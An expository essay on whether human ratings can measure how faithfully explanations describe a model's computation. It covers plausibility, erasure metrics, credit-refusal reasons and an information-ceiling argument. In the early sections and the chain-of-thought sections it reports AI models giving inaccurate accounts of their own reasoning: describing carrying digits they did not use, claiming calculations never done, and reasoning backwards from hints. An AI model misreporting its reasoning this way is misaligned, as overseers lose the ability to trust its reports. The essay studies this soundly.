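# Construct validity of human ratings of explanation faithfulness

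## What is being rated, and what makes a measurement valid

AI researchers often ask people to rate how faithful an explanation is, meaning how accurately it describes the way a model produced its output. The rater usually sees a question, the model's answer and the explanation, then picks a number, such as from 1 (not faithful) to 5 (fully faithful). Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for how well evidence and theory support interpreting such a number as a measure of the intended property. The construct validity of faithfulness ratings is an open question because raters do not see the computation that the explanation is supposed to describe.

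Suppose someone asks a language model for 36 + 59 and it outputs 95. When asked how it got there, its explanation is that it added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. If a rater has to score this explanation from 1 to 5, a 5 looks reasonable, because the arithmetic is right and most people learned the method at school.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, gave this explanation. When Anthropic's researchers looked inside the model, they found two computations running in parallel (*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, 2025). One produced a rough estimate of the total, the other worked out the last digit, and the model combined them. The explanation describes a different procedure, but nothing on the rater's screen shows the discrepancy. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts,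 and that the tools may create some of what they show. The finding is therefore good evidence against the carrying story, but not a full account of how the model adds.

### The kinds of explanation that people rate

In this field, an explanation is any text, highlight or set of scores offered as an account of why a model produced an output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) illustrates three forms with one fact-checking case, in which a model compares evidence with a claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA.

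A highlight explanation marks the parts of the input that mattered to the verdict. Most often it gives each word an importance score, so "Rodney" and "California" might score highest. It can also pair phrases, such as "the most populous county in the USA" in the claim with "Los Angeles County" in the evidence. A natural language explanation is a written justification, which may include facts that are not in the input. A chain of thought is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its answer.

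When a model answers first and explains afterwards, as with the sum, the explanation cannot have caused the answer, although it may still describe what did. A chain of thought comes before the answer, so the model can use it but may not. Anthropic's researchers found examples of both. When Claude had to compute the square root of 0.64, they could see the intermediate step, the square root of 64, inside the model as well as in the text. When it had to compute the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but they found no trace of one. When it was given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to that answer.

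People may also rate descriptions of a model's internal activity. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state where Dallas is, and found activity that they described as representing "Dallas is in Texas" and separate activity representing "the capital of Texas is Austin". When they replaced the Texas activity with activity for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. Someone who saw only the description and the answer would probably find the description convincing whether or not anyone had run that experiment.

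### Faithfulness and plausibility

Most current work takes its vocabulary from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a short opinion paper on natural language processing (NLP). It defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. "Reasoning process" can suggest something like human thought, so a more neutral term is "mechanism", meaning the computation in the model that produced the output. A follow-up by Jacovi and Goldberg, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful and whether or not the model was correct.

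The model's claim that it added 36 and 59 by carrying the one is plausible but unfaithful. If the model had instead written that it estimated the total at near 92, noticed that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5, and settled on 95, its explanation would be much closer to what the researchers found. Yet many raters might well mark that explanation down as muddled.

Highlights have the same problem. If an image classifier recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful highlight will cover the water and not the boat. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) concludes more generally that when a model works in an implausible way, a faithful explanation of it is implausible too, and a measure of plausibility will penalise it unfairly. Such a measure would mark down the highlight over the water, which is the one that would alert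 a developer to the fault.

Plausibility is nonetheless a popular criterion for evaluating explanations. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) cites a review of 312 papers that proposed new explainable AI (XAI) methods between 2014 and 2020. Of the 181 that included a quantitative evaluation, 68 used plausibility, more than used any of the other eleven criteria. Researchers can measure plausibility without collecting ratings by calculating how much a model's highlights overlap with highlights that people drew.

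"Faithfulness" also has a second meaning. In research on summaries, and on systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, an answer is faithful if the source text supports it. Participants in *AquiLLM* (2026), for example, rated from 1 to 5 how well a system's answers stayed grounded in the scientific context, comparing them with reference answers. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), two experts scored 50 answers alongside the passages that should support them, and 96% of their scores fell within 0.2 points of each other. Those experts could check each statement against a text, but someone rating an explanation of a model has no copy of the computation it has to match. Close agreement on whether a passage supports an answer is therefore little evidence that people can rate faithfulness to a model.

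The distinction matters most when somebody acts on the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who receives a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects how the model reached it. Suppose the explanation cites past convictions, but the score depended on the defendant's neighbourhood. The explanation gives the judge a reason to rely on the score and may keep them from asking about the neighbourhood, which they might have done without an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here. Some experimental evidence supports this worry. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* describes a study by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which misleading explanations increased the trust that 47 law students placed in an unfair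 model for bail decisions.

### The claim that people cannot judge faithfulness

Besides distinguishing faithfulness from plausibility, Jacovi and Goldberg argued that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model would not need the explanation. For similar reasons, they wrote, researchers cannot obtain correct faithfulness labels from people. On this view, human judgement of an explanation measures plausibility, whatever question raters are asked, and should not be used to evaluate faithfulness. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026), for example, still cites this claim in its discussion of how to evaluate explanations.

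They extended the warning to studies of whether explanations help people, using a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing than the punctuation, so they would trust the model more when it was right and perform better with the system than without it. The highlights would still be a false account of what the model relied on.

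There are reasons to doubt the thesis in its broadest form. Its first step requires a rater to understand the whole model, which is more than a person needs to reject one explanation of one output. For example, someone who knows nothing about the model except that deleting "California" left its fact-checking verdict unchanged has grounds to doubt a highlight that ranks that word first. The thesis is far stronger for a text-only rater, meaning a person or model that judges from the input, output and explanation, with no access to the model being explained or to experiments on it.

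Studies can also test people's predictions instead of asking for their opinions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) starts from the principle that reading a faithful explanation should make people better at predicting what the model does with similar inputs. An observer sees the model's answer to one question, with or without its explanation, and predicts its answer to a slightly altered question. The prediction is then checked against the model's real answer. The punctuation trick would help little here, since a hint that one answer is wrong reveals little about what the model will answer next. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves mention a related task, in which people guess the model's decision from only the input and the explanation.

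There is also some evidence in favour of direct ratings. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) tested explanations that differed in faithfulness and two other properties, presented as information from an "alien researcher" about alien health. Participants rated the accuracy of this information from −3 to 3, and perceived faithfulness differed between conditions as intended. But participants also rated the faithful explanations highly for sparsity, a separate property that concerns how few measurements a reader has to look at. The paper suggests that they may have taken the sparsity question to be about general usefulness. Ratings can therefore vary with faithfulness in at least one constructed setting, but it is less clear that participants distinguished the properties from one another.

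### Constructs, reliability and validity

Faithfulness is what psychologists call a construct, a property that a measurement should capture but that nobody can observe directly, like anxiety or mathematical ability. An operationalisation is a procedure that turns the construct into a score. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants saw a question, a language model's answer and, in some conditions, an explanation of why the answer was correct. They then answered yes or no when asked whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. A "yes" shows that a participant felt informed, but it would be a poor operationalisation of faithfulness because a person can feel just as well informed by a false account.

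A measurement can be reliable without being valid. A bathroom scale that always reads 3 kg too high is reliable, because its readings are consistent, but it is not a valid measure of weight, because those readings are wrong. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) treats random errors, which make repeated measurements inconsistent, as a problem of reliability and systematic errors as a problem of validity.

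A bathroom scale that is always off by the same amount gives the wrong weight, but it still shows correctly that somebody has lost 2 kg since last month, because the error cancels out. For this reason *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the main American guidance on testing, from AERA, APA and NCME, attaches validity to a particular interpretation of scores for a particular use, and advises against calling a test valid without qualification. Faithfulness ratings might be valid for predicting which explanations users will accept but not for inferring how the model works.

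If raters respond to plausibility, their error is worse than a constant 3 kg error in weight, which would still rank people in the right order. It is more like estimating weight from height. The estimates would be repeatable and often roughly right, since taller people tend to weigh more, but they would rank a tall thin person above a short heavy one. Plausibility might likewise track faithfulness when models work much as people expect, but not when a model does something strange. You can detect a faulty bathroom scale by putting a known weight on it. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) points out that AI benchmarks can't be checked this way, because they measure abstract constructs indirectly and no definite metric exists for them.

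Researchers can measure reliability with less difficulty, and two statistics are common. Cohen's kappa describes how often two raters choose the same category, after a correction for the agreement that chance alone would produce. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* gives the formula as

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe),

where Po is the observed agreement and Pe the agreement expected by chance. If two raters each call half of the explanations faithful, chance gives them 50% agreement; if they actually agree on 90%, kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The experts who labelled chains of thought as faithful or unfaithful for *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) reached values between 0.81 and 0.97.

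For numerical scores, such as 1 to 5, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the rated items. *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* follows a common guideline in which values below 0.5 are poor and values above 0.9 are excellent. The statistic has several versions. If one rater always scores a point higher than another, the consistency version is unaffected, while the absolute-agreement version falls. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, therefore recommend computing both, since a difference between them is a sign of systematic error. This comparison cannot reveal an error that all raters share, such as everyone scoring a point too high.

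To find an error that all raters share, researchers need evidence from outside the ratings, but first they need to define exactly what the ratings should measure. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach et al., 2025) borrows a scheme from the social sciences that separates a broad concept, its precise definition, the measurement instrument and the resulting measurements. For the sum, the broad concept is an honest account of how the model got 95. The instrument is the 1-to-5 question together with everything the rater sees, so a careful definition printed above the question will not help if the materials contain no information about the mechanism. The definition is also unsettled. Sun calls faithfulness an open validation problem, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes how existing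 tests differ in what they compare, how they assess the model's response and how they combine the results.

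## What a claim of faithfulness asserts about a model

Checking a faithfulness rating requires knowing which claim about the model the explanation is supposed to express. Suppose a classifier is given the film review "Dull, not funny", assigns a 95% probability that it is negative, and highlights the word "dull". The highlight could mean that "dull" was enough on its own for that prediction, that the prediction depended on it, or that it influenced the prediction more than either of the other words did. Some of these claims may be true and others false. A rater who gives the highlight 4 out of 5 could be judging any of them.

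Readers may also take a highlight to mean something that its designers never guaranteed. In some systems, one component selects words and another makes the decision from those words alone, so researchers usually count the highlight as faithful. But *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* points out that the first component could make the decision itself and encode it in its choice of words, for example by selecting words near the start of a text for one verdict and near the end for the other. Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether the positions of the selected words carried such information. In a news task where guessing would be right 25% of the time, a separate classifier that saw only the positions was right 35% to 42% of the time across three systems. This does not prove that the systems used such a code, but the usual definition of a faithful highlight would allow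 it.

### Three assumptions beneath existing tests

When Jacovi and Goldberg surveyed tests of faithfulness in 2020, they found no consistent definition, but they traced the tests back to three assumptions.

The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under this assumption, an explanation method is unfaithful if it explains two models differently even though they make the same decisions. An explanation that can make its own decisions, such as a decision tree, is also unfaithful if its decisions differ from the model's. The assumption can fail because different processes can produce the same outputs. For example, two programs can return the same total for every sum even though one carries the one and the other combines a rough estimate with the last digit, and faithful explanations of these programs would have to differ.

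The prediction assumption is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, an explanation that changes a lot after a tiny change to the input is suspect. But an image classifier might recognise a boat by its hull in one photograph and by the water in a nearly identical one, in which case the explanation should change.

The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. It underlies erasure tests, in which researchers delete the words that an explanation ranks highest and see whether the model's decision changes. The two words in "not funny", for example, do not contribute independently.

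Researchers mostly used these assumptions to show that a method was unfaithful, by finding a case that violated one of them. Jacovi and Goldberg thought this unproductive. An explanation is simpler than the computation it describes, so it loses information, and a thorough enough search will find an input where the two diverge. They proposed degrees of faithfulness instead, so that researchers could call a method faithful enough for a particular model and task, or for a group of similar inputs. They left the exact formulation to others. A graded scale suits a 1-to-5 rating better than a yes-or-no judgment does, but researchers still have to define the quantity it measures.

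### Sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that highlight their evidence, turned erasure into two measurements. Let s(x) be the probability that the model gives to its original verdict on the full input x, and let R be the set of highlighted words. Then

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R).

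A low sufficiency score is good because it means the highlighted words support the verdict almost as well as the full text does, and so is a high comprehensiveness score, which means the model's confidence drops when those words are removed.

The two can disagree about which of two highlights is better. Suppose the classifier gives these probabilities to different parts of the review:

| Words the model sees | Probability of "negative" |
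|---|---|
| Dull, not funny | 0.95 |
| not funny | 0.90 |
| Dull, not | 0.85 |
| Dull | 0.80 |
| not | 0.55 |
| Dull, funny | 0.40 |
| funny | 0.05 |

One explanation highlights "dull", which has a sufficiency of 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15 and a comprehensiveness of 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. Another highlights "not", which has a sufficiency of 0.95 − 0.55 = 0.40 and a comprehensiveness of 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55. "Dull" scores better on sufficiency, where lower is better, because it is nearly enough to support the verdict by itself. "Not" scores better on comprehensiveness, where higher is better, because deleting it leaves text that calls the film funny. Both results are correct for the same model.

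This reversal depends on a word, "funny", that pushes the model away from its verdict. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, by Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, gives an example with no such word, where the measures disagree even though adding a feature never lowers the score. Such reversals also occur with real models. DeYoung and colleagues compared several ways of scoring words, including attention weights and gradients (how sensitive the output is to each word). On five of their seven datasets, gradients beat attention on comprehensiveness but lost to it on sufficiency. The gaps in sufficiency were small, between 0.009 and 0.015. LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs for altered inputs, beat both methods on both measures in six of the seven datasets. So the choice of measure does not always change which method wins, but it can when their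 scores are close.

Infidelity applies to explanations that give every feature an importance score. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, defined it as

infidelity = E[(φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²].

Here φ is the list of importance scores and I is a random change to the input, drawn from a distribution the researcher chooses. φ·I is the drop in the model's score that the explanation predicts, and s(x) − s(x − I) is the actual drop. E is the average over all the changes, so infidelity is the mean squared error of the explanation's predictions, and lower is better.

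In the film review, deleting "dull" lowers the probability by 0.05, deleting "not" lowers it by 0.55, and deleting "funny" lowers it by 0.10. An explanation with exactly those importance scores has an infidelity of zero if the researcher deletes one word at a time. If the researcher deletes "dull" and "not" together, their scores add up to a drop of 0.60, but the probability falls by 0.90, from 0.95 to 0.05. The squared error for that deletion is 0.09, so the infidelity is no longer zero.

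Yeh and colleagues proved a general version of this point. If the changes are tiny and affect one feature at a time, the explanation with the lowest infidelity approaches the gradient. If they set one feature at a time to zero, the best explanation corresponds to the drop in the model's output that each removal causes. If they remove groups of features, with the groups weighted in a certain way, it corresponds to the Shapley value, which divides a joint effect among the features that produced it. A researcher who reports infidelity without the distribution of changes therefore omits what determines which explanation scores best.

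### The parts of a faithfulness specification

Shanklin and colleagues put such measures into a common form, which they call the faithfulness functional. It has three parts: a distribution of comparisons (ν), an assessment rule (ℓ) and an aggregation rule (Agg). Each comparison, ω, sets the original input against an altered one. The assessment rule turns the model's scores on the two inputs into a judgement of the explanation, and the aggregation rule combines the judgements. For an explanation e,

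faithfulness of e = Agg[ℓ(ω)], with ω drawn from ν.

A faithfulness specification is a particular choice of the three parts. The table shows four of the eight measures they rewrote this way, with signs set so that higher values are better.

| Measure | Altered input | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Only the highlighted words remain | Altered score minus original score | Mean of one comparison |
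| Comprehensiveness | The highlighted words are gone | Original score minus altered score | Mean of one comparison |
| Infidelity | A random change from a chosen distribution | Squared gap between predicted and actual drop, with a minus sign | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | A random set of features, of fixed size, takes baseline values | The actual drop, paired with the set's total importance | Correlation between the two |

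The last two rows both test importance scores against drops in the model's score, but infidelity is a stricter test than correlation. If every importance score is twice what it should be, the correlation is still perfect but the infidelity score is poor. The doubled scores might be good enough for a developer who only needs to know which features matter most, but not for one who needs to predict the size of an effect.

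### Where the disagreement comes from

Shanklin and colleagues distinguish three reasons measures of faithfulness might disagree. People may hold different concepts of faithfulness, with some requiring an explanation to match the model's internal computation and others only its behaviour. They may share a concept but specify it differently, for example by testing whether highlighted words are enough to produce the verdict or whether the verdict depends on them. Or they may agree on the specification but get different results because of measurement error.

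They argue that the measures they studied differ mainly in specification. Each measure checks a claim about the model against the model's scores, so they share a standard of accuracy, but each defines a different quantity, so better measurement would not make them converge. They also argue that faithfulness is a form of accuracy, which requires a definite claim, and that highlights and importance scores do not come with one. On this view, researchers should justify a specification for each use rather than look for the one correct measure.

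The argument is convincing for sufficiency and comprehensiveness, but its scope is narrow. The functional covers only measures that depend on the model's scores for different inputs, so part of the agreement about concepts follows from how the functional is defined. Two programs can return the same total for every sum even if only one of them works by carrying digits. An explanation that describes carrying would then be true of only one program, but comparing their outputs couldn't show which. Anyone who defines faithfulness as accuracy about the mechanism therefore also needs evidence from inside the model, so the disagreement is about what faithfulness means.

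Disagreement over chains of thought can have several sources at once. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) used three automatic classifiers to judge whether chains of thought acknowledged a misleading hint, in 10,276 cases where a language model had changed its answer to match the hint. A search for 38 text patterns labelled 74.4% of the chains faithful. Adding a panel of language models to judge the chains that the search missed raised the figure to 82.6%. A separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4, labelled 69.7% faithful. The classifiers also ranked the twelve models differently, with Qwen3.5-27B first under the panel method and seventh under Claude.

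Young attributes the gap to different constructs, since the text search looks for any mention of the hint, while Claude had to judge whether the hint was a reason for the answer. The results for flattering hints, which appeal to somebody's opinion, fit this account well. For these hints, the panel method accepted 883 chains as faithful that Claude rejected, and the reverse happened only twice. But if the only difference were that Claude applied a stricter standard, it would almost never accept a chain that the panel method rejects. It did so 722 times across all five types of hint, including 297 times for hints hidden in metadata, so at least some of the disagreement is probably ordinary error.

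A clearer case of measurement error comes from *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), which measures in two ways whether a model's answer needs its chain of thought. Researchers used an external criterion to predict how two models would rank. The gradient-based method produced the predicted order, and the attention-blocking method reversed it. Such checks require an independent criterion, and *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) acknowledges that most chains of thought have no gold-standard measure. Sun concludes from the same line of work that current measures capture distinct facets of faithfulness and that researchers should not treat them as interchangeable.

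### Reasons for refusing credit

The purpose of an explanation can settle some of these choices. US law requires lenders who refuse an application to give the principal reasons. Guidance from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) says these must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. Lenders need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The guidance sets no number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) reports that the bureau has since finalised a rule ending its use of statistical evidence of unintended discrimination under the same law, but according to Shanklin and colleagues, the duty to give reasons still stands.

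Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, proposed a procedure for choosing the reasons while working at the bank Wells Fargo. It compares the refused applicant with a reference applicant whom the model would approve. It then divides the difference between their scores among the factors, and the lender names the factors with the largest shares. The score is the log-odds of default, which rises with the predicted risk. With two factors, the share of the first is

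E₁ = ½{[f(D, D) − f(A, D)] + [f(D, A) − f(A, A)]},

where f is the score, D marks a value from the refused applicant and A a value from the approved one. In words, it is the effect of changing the first factor, averaged over whether or not the second has already changed.

The procedure works with any reference applicant, so someone has to choose one. Nair and colleagues mention an applicant with excellent values on every feature, one with typical values, and the nearest point at which the model would have approved the application. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval threshold. The notice is meant to explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and to help the applicant see where it fell short. The official guidance gives two example methods. One also compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score, and the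 other uses the average of all applicants, so the law permits a reference near the threshold but doesn't require it.

The notice serves its purpose less well when factors interact. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 to the score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 on their own, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The formula gives the short history ½(4 + 0) = 2 and heavy use the same, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. But changing either the credit history or the credit use alone would take the full 4 points off the score, whereas clearing the late payments would take off only 3. The notice would give the applicant no reason to check the lender's record of credit use, even if that record was wrong.

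Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve that problem but create another. Suppose both factors were bad and either one was enough to trigger the penalty of 4. Correcting only one would then change nothing, so the ranking would give both factors zero, although together they lower the applicant's score by 4 points. The formula would still give each factor 2, so it cannot distinguish this case from one in which correcting either factor removes the whole penalty. Shanklin and colleagues leave this choice open.

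*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) notes that even if the shares add up exactly to the difference in scores, this does not show that the reference was appropriate. The shares also do not identify which item to name when a factor combines several, such as a high balance and a low credit limit.

### Steps in a chain of thought

With a chain of thought, people often want to know which steps mattered. One way to define this is removal dependence, from Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*. A later step depends on an earlier one if deleting the earlier step, and keeping everything else, changes the meaning of the later step when the model writes it again. For a question q and a model M, step t depends on step c if

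M(q, steps 1 to t − 1) ≉ M(q, steps 1 to t − 1 without c),

where M gives the next step that the model writes and ≉ means "differs in meaning from". Levy and colleagues made the model always choose its most probable next word, so that chance could not cause the difference. Another language model then compared the old and new sentences on a scale from 0 to 10, where 2 or less counted as a change and 8 or more as no change.

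In one of their examples, a model has to work out how far James runs if he does three 60-metre sprints three times a week. At one point it writes that each sprint is 60 metres. Most readers would probably trace this to an earlier sentence that repeats the figures from the question, but deleting that sentence made no difference, perhaps because the figures are also in the question. Deleting "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" did change what the model wrote next. Levy and colleagues later used such cases to test human readers.

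A deletion test can miss a step that the model used. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that models can recover the correct answer after losing an important step, because the rest of the chain contains much of the same information. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) instead replaces a step with a corrupted one, lets the model rewrite everything that follows, and counts how often the final answer becomes wrong. This measures how much damage a corrupted step would do, not whether the model needed the original step.

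Even when researchers agree on which step to change, the result depends on how they change it. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026), editing the text of a step flipped the final answer of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, in 88% of cases. Changing the model's internal representation of the step produced the predicted new answer in 77% to 78% of cases on the same items.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure the importance of a step by its advantage, a term from reinforcement learning. It is the amount by which the step changes the probability of a particular final answer:

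A = Q − V.

V is the probability that the model reaches that answer if it continues from just before the step, and Q is the probability if it continues from just after. Researchers estimate both by letting the model finish many times from each point. If it reaches the answer in 30 of 50 attempts that start before the step and 45 of 50 that start after it, the advantage, Q − V, is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30.

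A step's effect can be measured on the probability of the correct answer or of the answer the model originally gave. When the model was wrong, this choice can reverse the sign of the effect, because a step that commits the model to a mistake makes its original answer more likely and the correct one less likely. For faithfulness, Du and colleagues use the original answer, since the aim is to explain what the model did.

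A step can be logically necessary and still have zero advantage. Suppose a model has to evaluate "(not False) and True", and its first step is to write that "not False" is True. The answer depends on that value. But a strong model will get the answer right every time, whether it starts before or after the step, so Q and V are both 1 and the advantage is zero. If the model had written that "not False" is False, it would probably have got the answer wrong, so the step would appear important in a test that corrupts it. Du and colleagues do not regard the zero as a flaw, because the step did not change the model's chance of answering correctly. The steps that the logic requires can therefore differ from the steps that changed the outcome.

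### What a rating form has to ask

The question "Is this explanation faithful?" can therefore refer to more than one quantity. In the film review, one rater might give the highlight on "dull" a 5 because the word alone was almost enough to produce the verdict, while another gives it a 1 because the verdict would hardly change without it. Both would be right about the model. Their average, 3, describes neither claim, and adding raters would only give a more precise average of answers to different questions.

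A usable question identifies the claim, the change to make and the result to look for. For example, the form could ask how far the probability of "negative" would fall if the word "dull" were deleted. The answer is 0.05, and researchers can check ratings against it. For a chain of thought, the form could ask whether the next step would change without a certain sentence, or whether that sentence made the final answer more likely. Raters who see only the text may have no good way of knowing, but researchers can measure their errors. An explanation of how a model added 36 and 59 needs a question about the computation itself, such as whether the model carried a one, and researchers would have to look inside the model to check the answers.

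## What can be learned about a mechanism from the text of an explanation

A text-only rater has to use the question, the answer and the explanation to work out how a model reached its answer, which is sometimes impossible. For example, suppose one program adds 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, and another does it by combining a rough estimate with the last digit. A researcher shows a rater one explanation that describes carrying and one that describes estimating, and asks which is faithful to the program that produced the answer. The researcher asks this once for each program, without saying which program was used. The rater sees the same text both times, so has no way to tell which explanation is faithful.

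The rater sees the same sum, answer and two explanations whether the program carries or estimates. A rater who always picks the carrying explanation is right about the carrying program and wrong about the estimating program, and so scores 50%. Picking it with any other probability p gives the same average, because the rater is right with probability p for the carrying program and 1 − p for the estimating program. Neither expertise nor a vote among many raters would improve the score.

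In the model-swap argument, swapping the models changes which explanation is faithful but nothing the rater can see. The score of 50% depends on the two programs appearing equally often. If nine in ten programs carried digits, a rater who knew this could be right 90% of the time by always picking the carrying explanation, but would still be wrong about every program that estimated.

*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) similarly argues that a measure that ignores the structure of a natural phenomenon gives the same score to a model that shares this structure and to one that only reproduces the outputs.

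According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 that a method explains nothing about a model if its output stays the same when researchers randomise the model's weights. A rater's scores are similarly uninformative about the model if they would stay the same after someone replaced it.

Seeing more of the model's answers would not always show which explanation is right. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a tiny model with an input, X, that is either on or off. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is on if either node is on. One explanation credits A, another credits B, and another credits both, and all of them predict the output correctly for every input. A researcher has to intervene on the nodes to tell these explanations apart. Turning A on while X is off switches the output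 on, which rules out the explanation that credits only B, and doing the same with B rules out the one that credits only A.

Researchers can create real swaps with known mechanisms by editing models, but explanations rarely come in such matched pairs. Most explanations probably carry some information about how the model worked, and the argument can be extended to allow for that.

### The information ceiling

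Let T be everything the rater sees, R the rating and F the explanation's true faithfulness, on whichever definition the researchers have chosen. For a text-only rater, R is independent of F given T. In other words, if two items look identical to the rater, knowing which one is faithful would not help anyone predict which will get the higher rating. It follows that

corr(R, F) ≤ √( Var(E[F | T]) / Var(F) ).

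E[F | T] is the average faithfulness of all items with a given text, which is the best estimate possible from the text alone. The fraction is the share of the variation in faithfulness that the text accounts for.

The proof is short. Because R and F are independent given T, the average of their product satisfies E[RF] = E[R × E[F | T]]. F and E[F | T] also have the same overall average, so

Cov(R, F) = Cov(R, E[F | T]).

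A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations:

Cov(R, E[F | T]) ≤ SD(R) × SD(E[F | T]).

Dividing both sides by SD(R) × SD(F) shows that the correlation between R and F is at most SD(E[F | T]) / SD(F). A rater reaches this bound by giving each item a rating equal to E[F | T], provided that E[F | T] varies with the text.

In the swap, each explanation is faithful half the time, so E[F | T] is always ½. Its variance is therefore zero, which makes the ceiling zero.

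Suppose half the texts in a collection carry a cue, such as a specific intermediate figure, and nothing else in the texts is informative about faithfulness. Explanations with the cue are faithful 60% of the time and those without it 40% of the time. If a faithful explanation counts as 1 and an unfaithful one as 0, the average is 0.5 and Var(F) is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. E[F | T] is either 0.6 or 0.4, each 0.1 from the average, so its variance is 0.1² = 0.01. The ceiling is √(0.01 / 0.25) = 0.2. Hiring more raters won't raise it, because their average rating also depends only on the text.

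A better cue would raise the ceiling. If explanations were faithful 90% of the time with the cue and 10% of the time without it, the ceiling would be 0.8.

The ceiling applies to a particular collection of models and texts, because a cue that is informative about one model's explanations may be useless for another's. The ceiling also assumes an ideal reader who knows exactly how each cue relates to faithfulness. Raters who never find out which explanations were faithful have little chance to learn this, so they may fall well below the ceiling.

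### From "cannot judge" to "how much does the text reveal?"

Jacovi and Goldberg wrote without qualification that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful. This is true of raters who see only the text when the model behind it is swapped. In other cases, these raters are limited by how much the text reveals, which researchers have to measure. Unfaithfulness may leave visible traces in those cases, and experts relied on this view when they labelled chains of thought for *FaithCoT-Bench*.

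Visible traces of unfaithfulness can be conclusive but rare. Suppose a tenth of explanations contain an obvious contradiction and are never faithful, while the rest are faithful half the time. A rater can reject every contradictory explanation with certainty, but the correlation between ratings and faithfulness across the whole collection cannot exceed about 0.30, because the text doesn't help the rater tell which of the remaining explanations are faithful.

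Some traces of a mechanism are both common and easy to spot in the text. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, a group that evaluates AI models, gave language models maths problems that they had failed in all ten attempts, along with a clue to the answer. If a model then got the problem right, it had almost certainly used the clue. OpenAI's o3 read the problem, the chain of thought and the answer, but not the clue, and judged whether the model had used one. It correctly identified 99.3% of the cases in which a model had used a clue and 96.2% of those in which it had not. It did about as well when the clue was simple enough for the model to understand without writing anything, even though the chains of thought often didn't mention such clues.

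With equal numbers of both kinds of case, those rates correspond to a correlation of about 0.96 between o3's verdicts and the truth, so the ceiling for that collection must be at least 0.96.

The cases with a clue and the cases without one came from different problems. For the cases without a clue, METR used problems that the model had solved at least once in ten attempts. A chain of thought that gets nowhere and then arrives at the right answer is a sign of a clue, but o3 may also have responded to the difficulty of the problems. METR also wrote an unusual prompt to make the models use the clues reliably. The result shows that text can reveal a great deal, though perhaps less when the problems are the same in both cases.

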